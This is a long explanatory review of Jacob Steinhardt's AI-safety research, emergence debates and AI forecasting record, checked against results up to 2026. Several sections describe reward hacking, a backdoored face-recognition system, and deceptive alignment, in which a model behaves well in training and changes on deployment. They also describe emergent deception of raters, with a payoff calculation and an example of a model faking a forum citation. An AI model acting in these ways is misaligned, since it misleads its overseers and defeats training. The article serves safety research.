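# Jacob Steinhardt on AI risk, forecasting and the case for interpretability

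## Steinhardt's research and his argument that larger models will behave in new ways

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on AI safety and on forecasting AI progress. He did his PhD at Stanford under Percy Liang and then a postdoc at OpenAI. The profile *Jacob Steinhardt* from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, lists him as an assistant professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer science. He is also chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit lab he co-founded and announced in October 2024.

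Steinhardt did some of his best-known work with others, which biographies can obscure. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a short biography from LawZero, another AI safety non-profit, presents him as the sole writer of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the sole designer of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The paper had six authors and MMLU had seven. He also built MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, with Dan Hendrycks and others.

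Steinhardt publishes his views on AI risk mostly on his blog, Bounded Regret, and cross-posts to the forum LessWrong. "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (October 2023) appears under his account there, jsteinhardt, but the title marks it as a guest post, so it can't be taken as his own position.

### Two lists of problems

While still at Stanford, Steinhardt wrote an early research agenda for AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), with five researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley. They deliberately avoided discussing superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios made the discussion speculative and imprecise. They focused instead on accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected.

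They sorted five problems by where the design goes wrong. If the designer writes down the wrong objective, the result may be harmful side effects or reward hacking. If the objective is right but takes too many resources to check often, the problem is scalable oversight. A system with a good objective can still do damage if it explores recklessly or meets conditions unlike those of its training.

Reward hacking is the problem most relevant to Steinhardt's later writing. It occurs when a system finds an easy way to score well on its formal objective while defeating the purpose behind it. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot could disable its own vision so that it finds no messes.

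Five years later the list had grown. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a group of four that included Steinhardt, divided the field into four areas:

- Robustness is about surviving rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car has to cope with a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
- Monitoring is about spotting hazards in a model. An attacker might plant a backdoor in a face-recognition system, so that anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery can get into the building.
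- Alignment is about giving systems objectives that match human values. In one boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.
- Systemic safety is about the setting in which people use AI, for example whether machine learning can find and patch insecure code before attackers exploit it.

The monitoring part already contains much of Steinhardt's later programme. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that large models often have abilities their designers don't know about. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gained the ability to do arithmetic as it was made larger, though nobody had explicitly trained it to. They therefore ask for tools to inspect models and "better foresee unexpected jumps in capabilities", and suggest trying to predict what a model can do from only its weights (the numbers set during training). They also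 want machine learning to help political leaders forecast events, and propose testing these forecasting systems on past events, using only data from before each one.

### More is different

In 2022 Steinhardt wrote a series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*, on how to think about the risks of systems that don't exist yet when new abilities may appear without warning. He describes two camps. People who take what he calls the Engineering approach look at problems that current systems already have and ask which will get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach reason about very advanced systems in the limit, often through thought experiments that no current system could act out. Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side, and he says most machine-learning researchers have roughly no sympathy for the Philosophy approach. In the series, he argues for giving it some weight.

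The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that quantitative changes can produce qualitatively different phenomena. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt (2022) gives the example of uranium, which does nothing special in small amounts but sustains a nuclear reaction when enough of it is packed densely. Another example is DNA, which is large enough to encode a genome, while small molecules such as calcium can't usefully encode information. He uses *emergence* for any qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale, and *phase transition* only for the sharp cases. Economic specialisation therefore counts as emergence, even though it grew gradually as populations did.

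He then lists four cases from machine learning. The price of a gigabyte of storage fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, which made learning from data practical decades after researchers had first discussed it. Faster hardware later made deep neural networks practical too. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained them to do so. On one translation measure, GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 25 between models of 100 million and 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In the last case, called "grokking", a network trained on certain logic and mathematics datasets got every training example right after 1,000 steps but almost no unseen examples. At around 100,000 steps its accuracy on unseen examples suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

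Steinhardt dates these shifts to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that trends are breaking more and more often. Pure trend extrapolation is therefore self-defeating, because extrapolating this trend means expecting other trends to break. The argument is clever, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on four data points of different kinds: cheap storage changed what researchers could attempt, while few-shot learning was a new ability of trained models. He concedes that selection bias and recency probably affect the list, though he offered to bet on more phase transitions.

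One reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* made a sharper complaint in the comments, saying that all the post's evidence came from engineering and none of it showed that philosophers had predicted any of these shifts better. The reply was that neither approach is inferior, and that a mix closer to 50/50 would be wiser than the field's default, which might be 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy. This position is reasonable, but the reply doesn't provide the track record the reader asked for.

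### Thought experiments as a guide

In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt compares future AI systems with several reference classes, as forecasters do, and calls these classes anchors. Current machine learning is the obvious anchor, but it misses abilities that haven't appeared yet. Humans are another, because we can expect future models to catch up on things people do well and current models do badly. But this anchor makes it easy to read too much human behaviour into a machine. So he adds a third, which is to imagine the system as an ideal optimiser and ask what it would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which covers the planet in paperclip factories because someone asked it for paperclips, comes from this kind of reasoning.

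Steinhardt thinks such thought experiments are good at finding large problems but poor at details. Early ones involved a single AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous spread of abilities. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he weights each source by how much he trusts it, giving 4 to current machine learning, 3 to complex systems (brains, ecosystems, organisations), 2 to thought experiments and 0.3 to humans. When his other, smaller entries are included, thought experiments get just under a fifth of the total weight.

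*ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* works through one thought experiment in full. A designer trains a model with a reward function, *R*. At each step the model takes an action, *R* gives it a score, and the training process adjusts the model towards actions that score higher. Now suppose that the model is a perfect optimiser of some different reward, *r*, and that it values future rounds almost as much as the present one. (Steinhardt says outright that this is unrealistic.)

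A short-sighted model would take whichever action is best by *r*, and training would then alter it until it stopped. A far-sighted model does better by *r* if it takes the action that is best by *R* throughout training, because training then has nothing to correct and leaves the model as it is. After release, when the model is no longer updated, it can take the *r*-best action every time. This is called deceptive alignment, because the model's behaviour looks aligned throughout training and changes on deployment.

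Steinhardt's first reaction was that the idea was crazy. He came to distrust that reaction, since it rested on current models being bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own situation, and either ability could emerge. Other doubts survived:

- A model that really is aligned reaches the same minimum of training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so nothing in the loss favours the deceptive one.
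- Models usually learn a reward function faster than they learn a way of acting on it. By the time a system can make long-term plans, it should already represent the intended reward well.
- Most agents, humans included, don't maximise any particular reward function.
- It's a specific and complex story about the future, and such stories are almost always wrong.

Steinhardt came to expect something like deceptive alignment, but different in many details. Because a model that scores well in training may behave differently elsewhere, he became more interested in supervising how models reach their outputs, for instance through interpretability. He also wanted to study whether models develop "drives", persistent tendencies like human curiosity or hunger. He returned to this subject in late 2023.

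He closes the post with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago. A pile of uranium 56 layers high would have done nothing, but an unsupervised pile of 57 layers would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby. Fermi knew from theory and constant measurement where the threshold was, and he had cadmium rods ready to slow the reaction. Steinhardt argues that AI researchers lack comparable measurements and controls.

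Steinhardt ends the series by claiming, against the Philosophy camp, that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far, even across emergent shifts. He notes that adversarial examples, small changes to an input that make a network err, have turned up in every network he knows of since their discovery in 2013. He also cites biology, where research on viruses that infect bacteria led to discoveries that held for far more complex organisms. One commenter replied that those biologists already knew a good deal about humans, the organisms they hoped to generalise to, whereas nobody has seen a general machine intelligence. Steinhardt accepts that measurement won't help against a deceptive AI much smarter than people, since it could tamper with the results, so he thinks researchers have to steer training away from producing one.

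### Deception and planning

Predicting that a particular ability will emerge requires a reason to expect that ability, beyond the fact that emergence happens. A year later, Steinhardt offered two general reasons in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (February 2023).

His first principle is that if an ability would lower training loss, it will probably appear, even if current models show little of it. Loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow, and improved abilities must account for the fall. For example, learning to add helps a model predict training text that contains sums. His second principle is that complex heuristics displace simple ones as models get larger and train on more and better data. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, made large models perform better but small models perform worse, because the small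 models' own intermediate steps misled them.

Both principles explain past developments better than they predict future ones. Steinhardt notes that the first doesn't clearly predict chain-of-thought, which is why he needs the second. He also notes that in this case people made the switch, by learning to prompt differently. Neither principle indicates when new behavior will appear, and he allows that loss might level off or that other abilities might lower it instead.

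He applies them to models that learn from human ratings. He defines deception as a model misleading its supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as much reward. The definition does not require intent. Mild cases already existed in early 2023, such as ChatGPT wrongly claiming not to know an answer. He expected worse as models gathered more data on raters and their blind spots, held conversations long enough to tailor answers to one person, and gained the ability to act. For example, if raters prefer answers that agree with them and cite a source, a model with internet access could create a fake account, post the agreeable answer on a forum and link to it.

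Why might this come on suddenly? Steinhardt gives a small calculation. Raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody catches gets 6.5, and one that a rater does catch gets 1. If *p* is the chance of getting away with it, deception pays on average when

6.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 6,

that is, when *p* is above about 91%. A model that would succeed 90% of the time should never try, and one that would succeed 92% of the time should always try. Steinhardt softens this at once: the chance of success varies from question to question, so deception would spread across questions more gradually.

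Under the formula, harsher penalties delay deception but don't eliminate it. If the score for a caught deception drops from 1 to −10, the threshold rises to 97%, and raters almost never catch the deception that still appears.

The other ability he worries about is optimisation, which he measures by the number and variety of strategies a system considers to reach a goal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looked far ahead, but only at moves on a board. An AI personal assistant with internet access and the ability to run code could combine long plans with a wide range of actions. If its job were to maximise a user's success and well-being, it might slowly persuade the user to accept lower standards of success.

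Steinhardt argues that even a model trained only to predict the next word could learn to plan. People write with plans in mind, and novels and histories follow characters who have plans, so representing plans lowers training loss. Planning is also a complex heuristic, with several steps that must all go right, and such heuristics win out over simpler ones as models get larger. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses, could then direct this ability towards longer-term goals.

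Some experiments already supported the link to reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four reinforcement-learning environments with flawed reward functions and varied the agents' model size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply past a capability threshold. Steinhardt's post also cites work by Gao and colleagues in which reward hacking grew along smooth curves, so his evidence is mixed on how abrupt the problem is. He thought it more than 50% likely that both emergent deception and emergent optimisation would lead to reward hacking in future models.

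### Are the jumps real?

The main challenge to this came later in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models.

Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and *p* rises smoothly with scale. If the score counts only fully correct answers, accuracy on an *L*-digit answer is roughly *p* to the power *L*. For a five-digit answer, accuracy is 3% when *p* is 50%, 17% when it is 70% and 59% when it is 90%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

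Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the outputs fixed but switched to a score that counts errors, the jumps became smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models performed above chance. They also reviewed claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

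Gaps between model sizes can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues could query only four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, and they had no data on how performance changes between the two.

This criticism applies to Steinhardt less than it first seems. Schaeffer and colleagues are criticizing the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), on which performance stays near random until a critical scale and then rises well above it. Steinhardt's 2022 definition explicitly includes gradual change, and a model that slowly becomes able to add has still become a different kind of tool. But he wasn't consistent, because in the 2023 post he cites that same paper and calls emergent properties "by nature discontinuous", which is the claim Schaeffer and colleagues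 dispute. Their criticism also weakens his case against extrapolation, since a trend that seems to break under one metric may continue smoothly under another. Someone still has to pick the right metric in advance, though, and sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, as with an invoice, where a single wrong digit makes the whole invoice wrong.

Later research has found some jumps that don't depend on the choice of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of partly trained models on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval. Performance rose sharply once training loss fell below a certain level. This happened with accuracy and with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the error in its probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*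 (November 2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions inside networks during single training runs. According to the survey, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

The deception threshold doesn't depend on how researchers measure performance. In Steinhardt's example, a smooth rise in skill from 90% to 92% changes which choice earns more reward. Counting how often a model deceives would give little warning of that change. Testing how well it can deceive when instructed to might give more, since that skill could rise steadily long before the model had any reason to use it.

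## The benchmark forecasts of 2021 to 2025 and how they turned out

In August 2021, Steinhardt and his research group launched a contest to see how well people could predict trends in machine learning. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded the contest, which ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years.

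- MATH, which Steinhardt had built with others, consists of competition problems for high-school students, with no answers to choose from. The best system in 2021 got 6.9%. Computer science undergraduates got between 40% and 90%, as Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper note on their blog, Planned Obsolescence.
- MMLU, another of his joint projects, has multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams. Guessing earns about 25%, and an expert in each subject would get about 90%.
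- Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos of people handling objects.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can still classify small photographs after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels to fool it.

The crowd predicted that the best MATH score would reach 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised at how high these numbers were. Continuing the trend would give about 80% by 2028, which he said seemed wild. The first results came in mid-2022:

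| Benchmark | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had given full probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges they had thought 90% likely to contain the answer.

The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. The record came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical and technical writing, and Google released the result on June 30, the date the forecasts were for. By Steinhardt's account, Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. If Google had waited a day, the crowd's forecast would have been too high. Its forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low, since the crowd had originally predicted 21% and the result was 69.6%.

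### Capabilities and robustness

Systems beat the forecast on the three benchmarks that measure ability and fell short on the one that measures robustness. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

One benchmark is weak support for that. The robustness score was 3.8 points below the forecast, within the range that forecasters had thought plausible, and the video score was 2.3 points above its forecast. Resisting altered pixels in tiny photographs is also a small part of safety, and has little to do with, say, whether a model deceives the people rating it. Because the contest compared progress with expectations, a shortfall could mean that forecasters had been too hopeful about robustness, even if research on it was moving at a normal pace.

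### How far to blame the forecasters

Perhaps the forecasters weren't very good. The prizes were small, and Steinhardt calculated that with 60 to 70 participants the average payout was about $20 per question. It was probably lower for 2022, because only $3,000 of the $30,000 total went to the first year. If the contest's six questions, including two about computing power, shared that equally, each participant could expect about $8 per question.

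Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, which may have made them look more confident than they were. Forecasters used to geopolitical questions may have lacked the skills to forecast AI.

Steinhardt had a good check on this because he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Using a tool that let them enter any probability distribution, the forecasters gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026. Minerva reached that level four years early.

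Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, had topped the leaderboard of another forecasting platform, yet he placed 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 round. He thought a better interface might have fixed his MMLU forecast, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been an outlier. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he says he underestimated how many easy improvements remained after GPT-3. He also gave too little weight to how fast models usually master a new language benchmark. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, one such benchmark, in about a year and a half.

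Steinhardt later conceded that the Hypermind participants hadn't seemed very good at AI questions, or hadn't tried hard enough. But he had expected even less progress than they did, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than he had. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

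*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated AI progress rather than underestimated it. Lifland cited that finding as a reason not to change his views too much because of two benchmarks.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts

Steinhardt challenged researchers to register predictions for the following year, and in July 2022 he published his own in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. They came out of a one-hour meeting with his research group.

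The group tried several ways to forecast progress on MATH. One, which Steinhardt calls first-order forecasting, extended the past rate of 2.9 points a month and gave 85% by June 2023. Progress on new benchmarks usually slows after a big early jump, so he guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of the old pace, which gave 71%.

Adding up likely improvements to Minerva also gave a forecast of 71%. Minerva answered each problem many times and took the most common answer, for example, and a better way of choosing among the answers could easily add 8 points, and perhaps as many as 25. The group also estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress at all, based on how often labs had published major language models. Steinhardt settled on a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus crowd's forecast was 74%.

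The actual result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had put a 41% chance on a score that low or lower. The MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th percentile, so he had slightly underestimated progress there.

These are good forecasts, but they're weak evidence of how well calibrated Steinhardt is. Over many questions, about a tenth of results should fall below a well-calibrated forecaster's 10th percentile and another tenth above the 90th. Steinhardt had only two questions, as he acknowledges. The results weren't independent either, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and OpenAI researchers fine-tuned it to set the MATH record.

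He was also the judge of his own MATH forecast if the result was ambiguous, which he called "a bit sketchy". The same OpenAI paper included a score about 10 points higher, which didn't count because the researchers had trained on data the rules excluded. Counting it would have put the result near his 70th percentile.

Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could check that too. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened. He attributed about 8 of the 19 points gained to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 5 to GPT-4's size and 4 to a better balance between model size and training data. These were guesses, since OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4.

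In his forecasts, Steinhardt forgot that new models would train on more data, and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respect. For instance, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on far less mathematical text than Google had used for Minerva. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models. GPT-4 set the record without the step-by-step prompting he had thought might help.

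### Experts, crowds and superforecasters

In 2023 Steinhardt ranked everyone who had made comparable forecasts. He put the Metaculus crowd first, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from a tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 and wrote up in 2023. The superforecasters were generalists with strong records on other subjects. He ranked the Hypermind forecasters last.

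Hypermind's last place is easy to justify. Its forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range, even though they had a month longer than Steinhardt. Steinhardt had written that their MMLU median seemed too low when it stood at 72.5%, because a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would already get about 74%.

The middle of the ranking is less certain. Karger and colleagues had asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt couldn't score their participants on the 2023 results. Instead he used the Metaculus crowd's August 2023 forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the truth. Each group in the tournament had in effect named a score that it thought models had only a 5% chance of beating. The Metaculus crowd put the chance of beating the superforecasters' figures at about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the experts' figures, the chances were 15% and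 30%. This method makes any forecast close to the crowd's look good, even if the crowd is wrong.

Later results supported him. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks than the tournament's participants had expected. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

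Steinhardt became more optimistic that experts could forecast well with some training and the right incentives. In 2022 he had judged them by hallway conversations, whereas the tournament's experts wrote down numbers and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. He also noted that experts who choose to register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's work as evidence that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the two years involved different people and nobody had measured the researchers' calibration in the first year.

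### The results for 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt does not seem to have published a third review, and Hypermind does not seem to have published results for the last two years of the contest. A matching Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed in June 2025 and was still unresolved that October.

In a different Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the best result by January 1, 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The Hypermind crowd had predicted 52% for June 2025, six months later. AI had also passed the 80% that Steinhardt found hard to believe for 2028, more than three years early. The Metaculus crowd of July 2022 already knew about Minerva, but its median forecast of 88% for June 2025 was still too low.

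Forecasters did better on the benchmarks that came next. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted scores about a year ahead, as in the first Hypermind round. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual), and too high on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

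The respondents were unusual, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Yet even they predicted combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They had become better at predicting benchmarks, but were less accurate about AI's effects on the economy.

### AI systems as forecasters

Steinhardt also hoped that AI could take over some of the forecasting. In 2022 his group released Autocast, a collection of questions from past forecasting tournaments and news articles sorted by date. A model could answer each question using only news from before the outcome, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. Models did significantly worse than people. Steinhardt pointed out that models had been bad at MATH a year before, and asked whether they could improve as quickly at forecasting.

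In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Steinhardt and colleagues built a system that searched for relevant news, made several forecasts and combined them. On average, it was nearly as accurate as the combined forecasts of people on competitive forecasting platforms. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models scored better than the human crowd but significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

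Testing models on past questions is risky because the answer can leak in through search results or training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, describes a system that appeared to beat the human crowd on 177 past questions. When Halawi tried different questions, the result did not replicate.

Metaculus avoids this problem by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It compares a team of the best AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. The professionals led in all four comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 9 to 20 points per question, and their lead was largest in the last one.

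Professional forecasters were still ahead of AI in May 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The best single model trailed them by about 16 points, though leading models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. If the trend stayed linear, simple bots, which rely on one prompt, would pass the professionals around June 2027. More elaborate bots could pass them sooner, since in autumn 2025 the top five beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. MATH scores had risen from 7% to 95% in under four years, but nearly four years after Autocast, AI forecasters had overtaken the general public and not the professionals.

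Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes claims that AI has caught up with the best people. Its paper *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* argues that Metaculus professionals are not the same as the company's own Superforecasters, who work in teams and must answer at least 100 questions before it will consider certifying them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but on ForecastBench, a separate test by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). Extending the trend, the institute projected that AI would match them around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

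## The 2023 forecast of GPT-2030 and how it compares with AI in 2026

Minerva's MATH score surprised Steinhardt in 2022, and GPT-4 surprised many other people in March 2023. He blamed the common habit of looking at the best system available and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. He calls this a zeroth-order forecast and thinks it is inadequate in a field that moves as fast as machine learning. He prefers first-order forecasting, which he had already tried on MATH, with adjustments for factors that could slow progress or speed it up.

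In June 2023 he published a forecast that applied this method to language models in general. It describes GPT2030, a hypothetical system with the abilities, speed and computing resources he projected for large models in 2030. He made five claims about it:

- It will be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps at designing proteins.
- It will process words 5 times as fast as a person thinks (range 0.5 to 20).
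- The computing power that trained it could run it for 1.8 million human-years of work (400,000 to 10 million).
- Its copies will share what they learn, which amounts to 2,500 human-years of learning a day.
- Its training data will go beyond text and images, possibly to molecular structures, network traffic and brain scans, so it may understand subjects that people have little feel for.

The ranges cover the middle half of his probability, and he said they were probably too narrow.

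### Where the 1.8 million years comes from

A company that has just trained a large model has enough computers to run many copies of it. Steinhardt uses the term "training overhang" for the ratio of the compute used to train a model to the compute needed to run it, and he expresses this ratio in years of human thought.

GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Each forward pass, which produces one token (a word or part of a word), takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Steinhardt puts human thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, so

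9 × 10¹¹ ÷ 500 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁹ minutes ≈ 3,400 years.

These are years of thinking around the clock, without sleep or weekends.

For 2030, one study of past models projected a training run of 4.7 × 10²⁸ operations and the Metaculus crowd predicted 2.3 × 10²⁷, so he chose a value between them, 10²⁸. That is about 33,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The overhang grows much more slowly, because a bigger model also takes more compute to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result on how best to use training compute, model size and training data should each grow as the square root of that compute. The overhang then also grows as the square root, by a factor of about 180, to 620,000 years.

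GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training compute budget. A model of the ideal size would have needed a quarter of the compute to run, so he multiplied by 4 and got 2.5 million years.

He then allowed for a shortage of data. If high-quality text were a strict limit, the overhang would grow only 8-fold by 2030 instead of 180-fold. If models generated their own training text, which takes extra computation, it might grow 300-fold. He guessed between 12-fold and 200-fold, with a central estimate of 100-fold.

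These steps give 3,400 × 4 × 100, or 1.36 million, not 1.8 million. To reach 1.8 million, the central factor would have to be about 130, and he doesn't explain the difference in his appendix. The bottom of his range is also odd, because a 12-fold increase gives about 160,000 years, well under 400,000. Neither slip matters much when the range spans a factor of 25, but the 1.8 million figure looks more exact than it is.

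*How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the learning figure follows from the same estimate. If training took at most 1.2 years, the same computers could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Steinhardt rounds this down to a million copies, which together gain roughly 2,500 years of experience in a day. One commenter doubted that these years are worth as much as human ones, because people look for gaps in their knowledge and follow a subject for years, while a chatbot answers its users, who mostly ask about things they expect it to do well.

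### Trading copies for speed

A company can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. It can spread each calculation over more chips and replace *k*³ copies with a single copy that is *k*² times as fast, though total output falls by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, a model that runs at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, and total output would fall to a fifth.

Steinhardt first wrote that this would let 360,000 copies each do a year's work in three days. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI takeoff, pointed out that this would mean getting compute for free, and Steinhardt corrected the claim. By his formula, the number of copies falls from 1.8 million to 14,400.

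His other timing claim has a similar problem. He says that at 5 times human speed, GPT2030 could do its 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. But however fast each copy runs, that work would take the computers that trained the model as long as the training did. The 2.4-month figure is therefore right if training took about 2.4 months. If it took 1.2 years, the company would have to wait that long for the work or buy more computers.

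### The forecast against 2026

| Area | Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Met early |
| Machine-learning research | Models run experiments and write them up; people give direction and judge the results | Met early |
| Coding | Superhuman | On course |
| Hacking | Superhuman | On course |
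| Speed | 5 times human | On course |
| Work without human help | Several human-equivalent days | On course |
| Training compute | 10²⁸ operations | Undecided |
| Robotics | 40% chance that a general-purpose model can assemble a scale-model Ferrari | Undecided |

The only errors among Steinhardt's eight predictions are in timing, where progress was faster than he expected. Mathematics is the clearest example. He cited a Metaculus forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. By late 2026 models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades. In 2023 Steinhardt had also given even odds that, if GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty at UC San Diego were given five random theorems from a combinatorics journal, GPT2030 would prove more of them than the median professor,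 and faster.

He expected progress in machine-learning research to be less complete, because good judgement is hard to check automatically. This forecast has held up well. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The evaluation non-profit METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

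*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested at coding. But superhuman performance on tests hasn't extended to every kind of programming. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). AI's better-than-expected Cybench score in 2025 fits Steinhardt's prediction about hacking, though a benchmark can't show that models beat the best human hackers.

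Models quickly reached the speed in Steinhardt's median forecast. A commenter on his post reported that one version of GPT-4 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after its release in November 2023, 6 times his figure for humans. It later slowed to 1,200. But tokens per minute can overstate the speed of newer models, which often write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Steinhardt's compute forecast requires training compute to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year from GPT-3 onwards. That rate is not extreme, but the forecast is hard to check because leading labs seldom publish their training budgets. The forecast about the model Ferrari is also unresolved. Steinhardt expected robotics to lag because physical data is expensive to collect and evolution has made people good at handling objects.

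### How long a model can work alone
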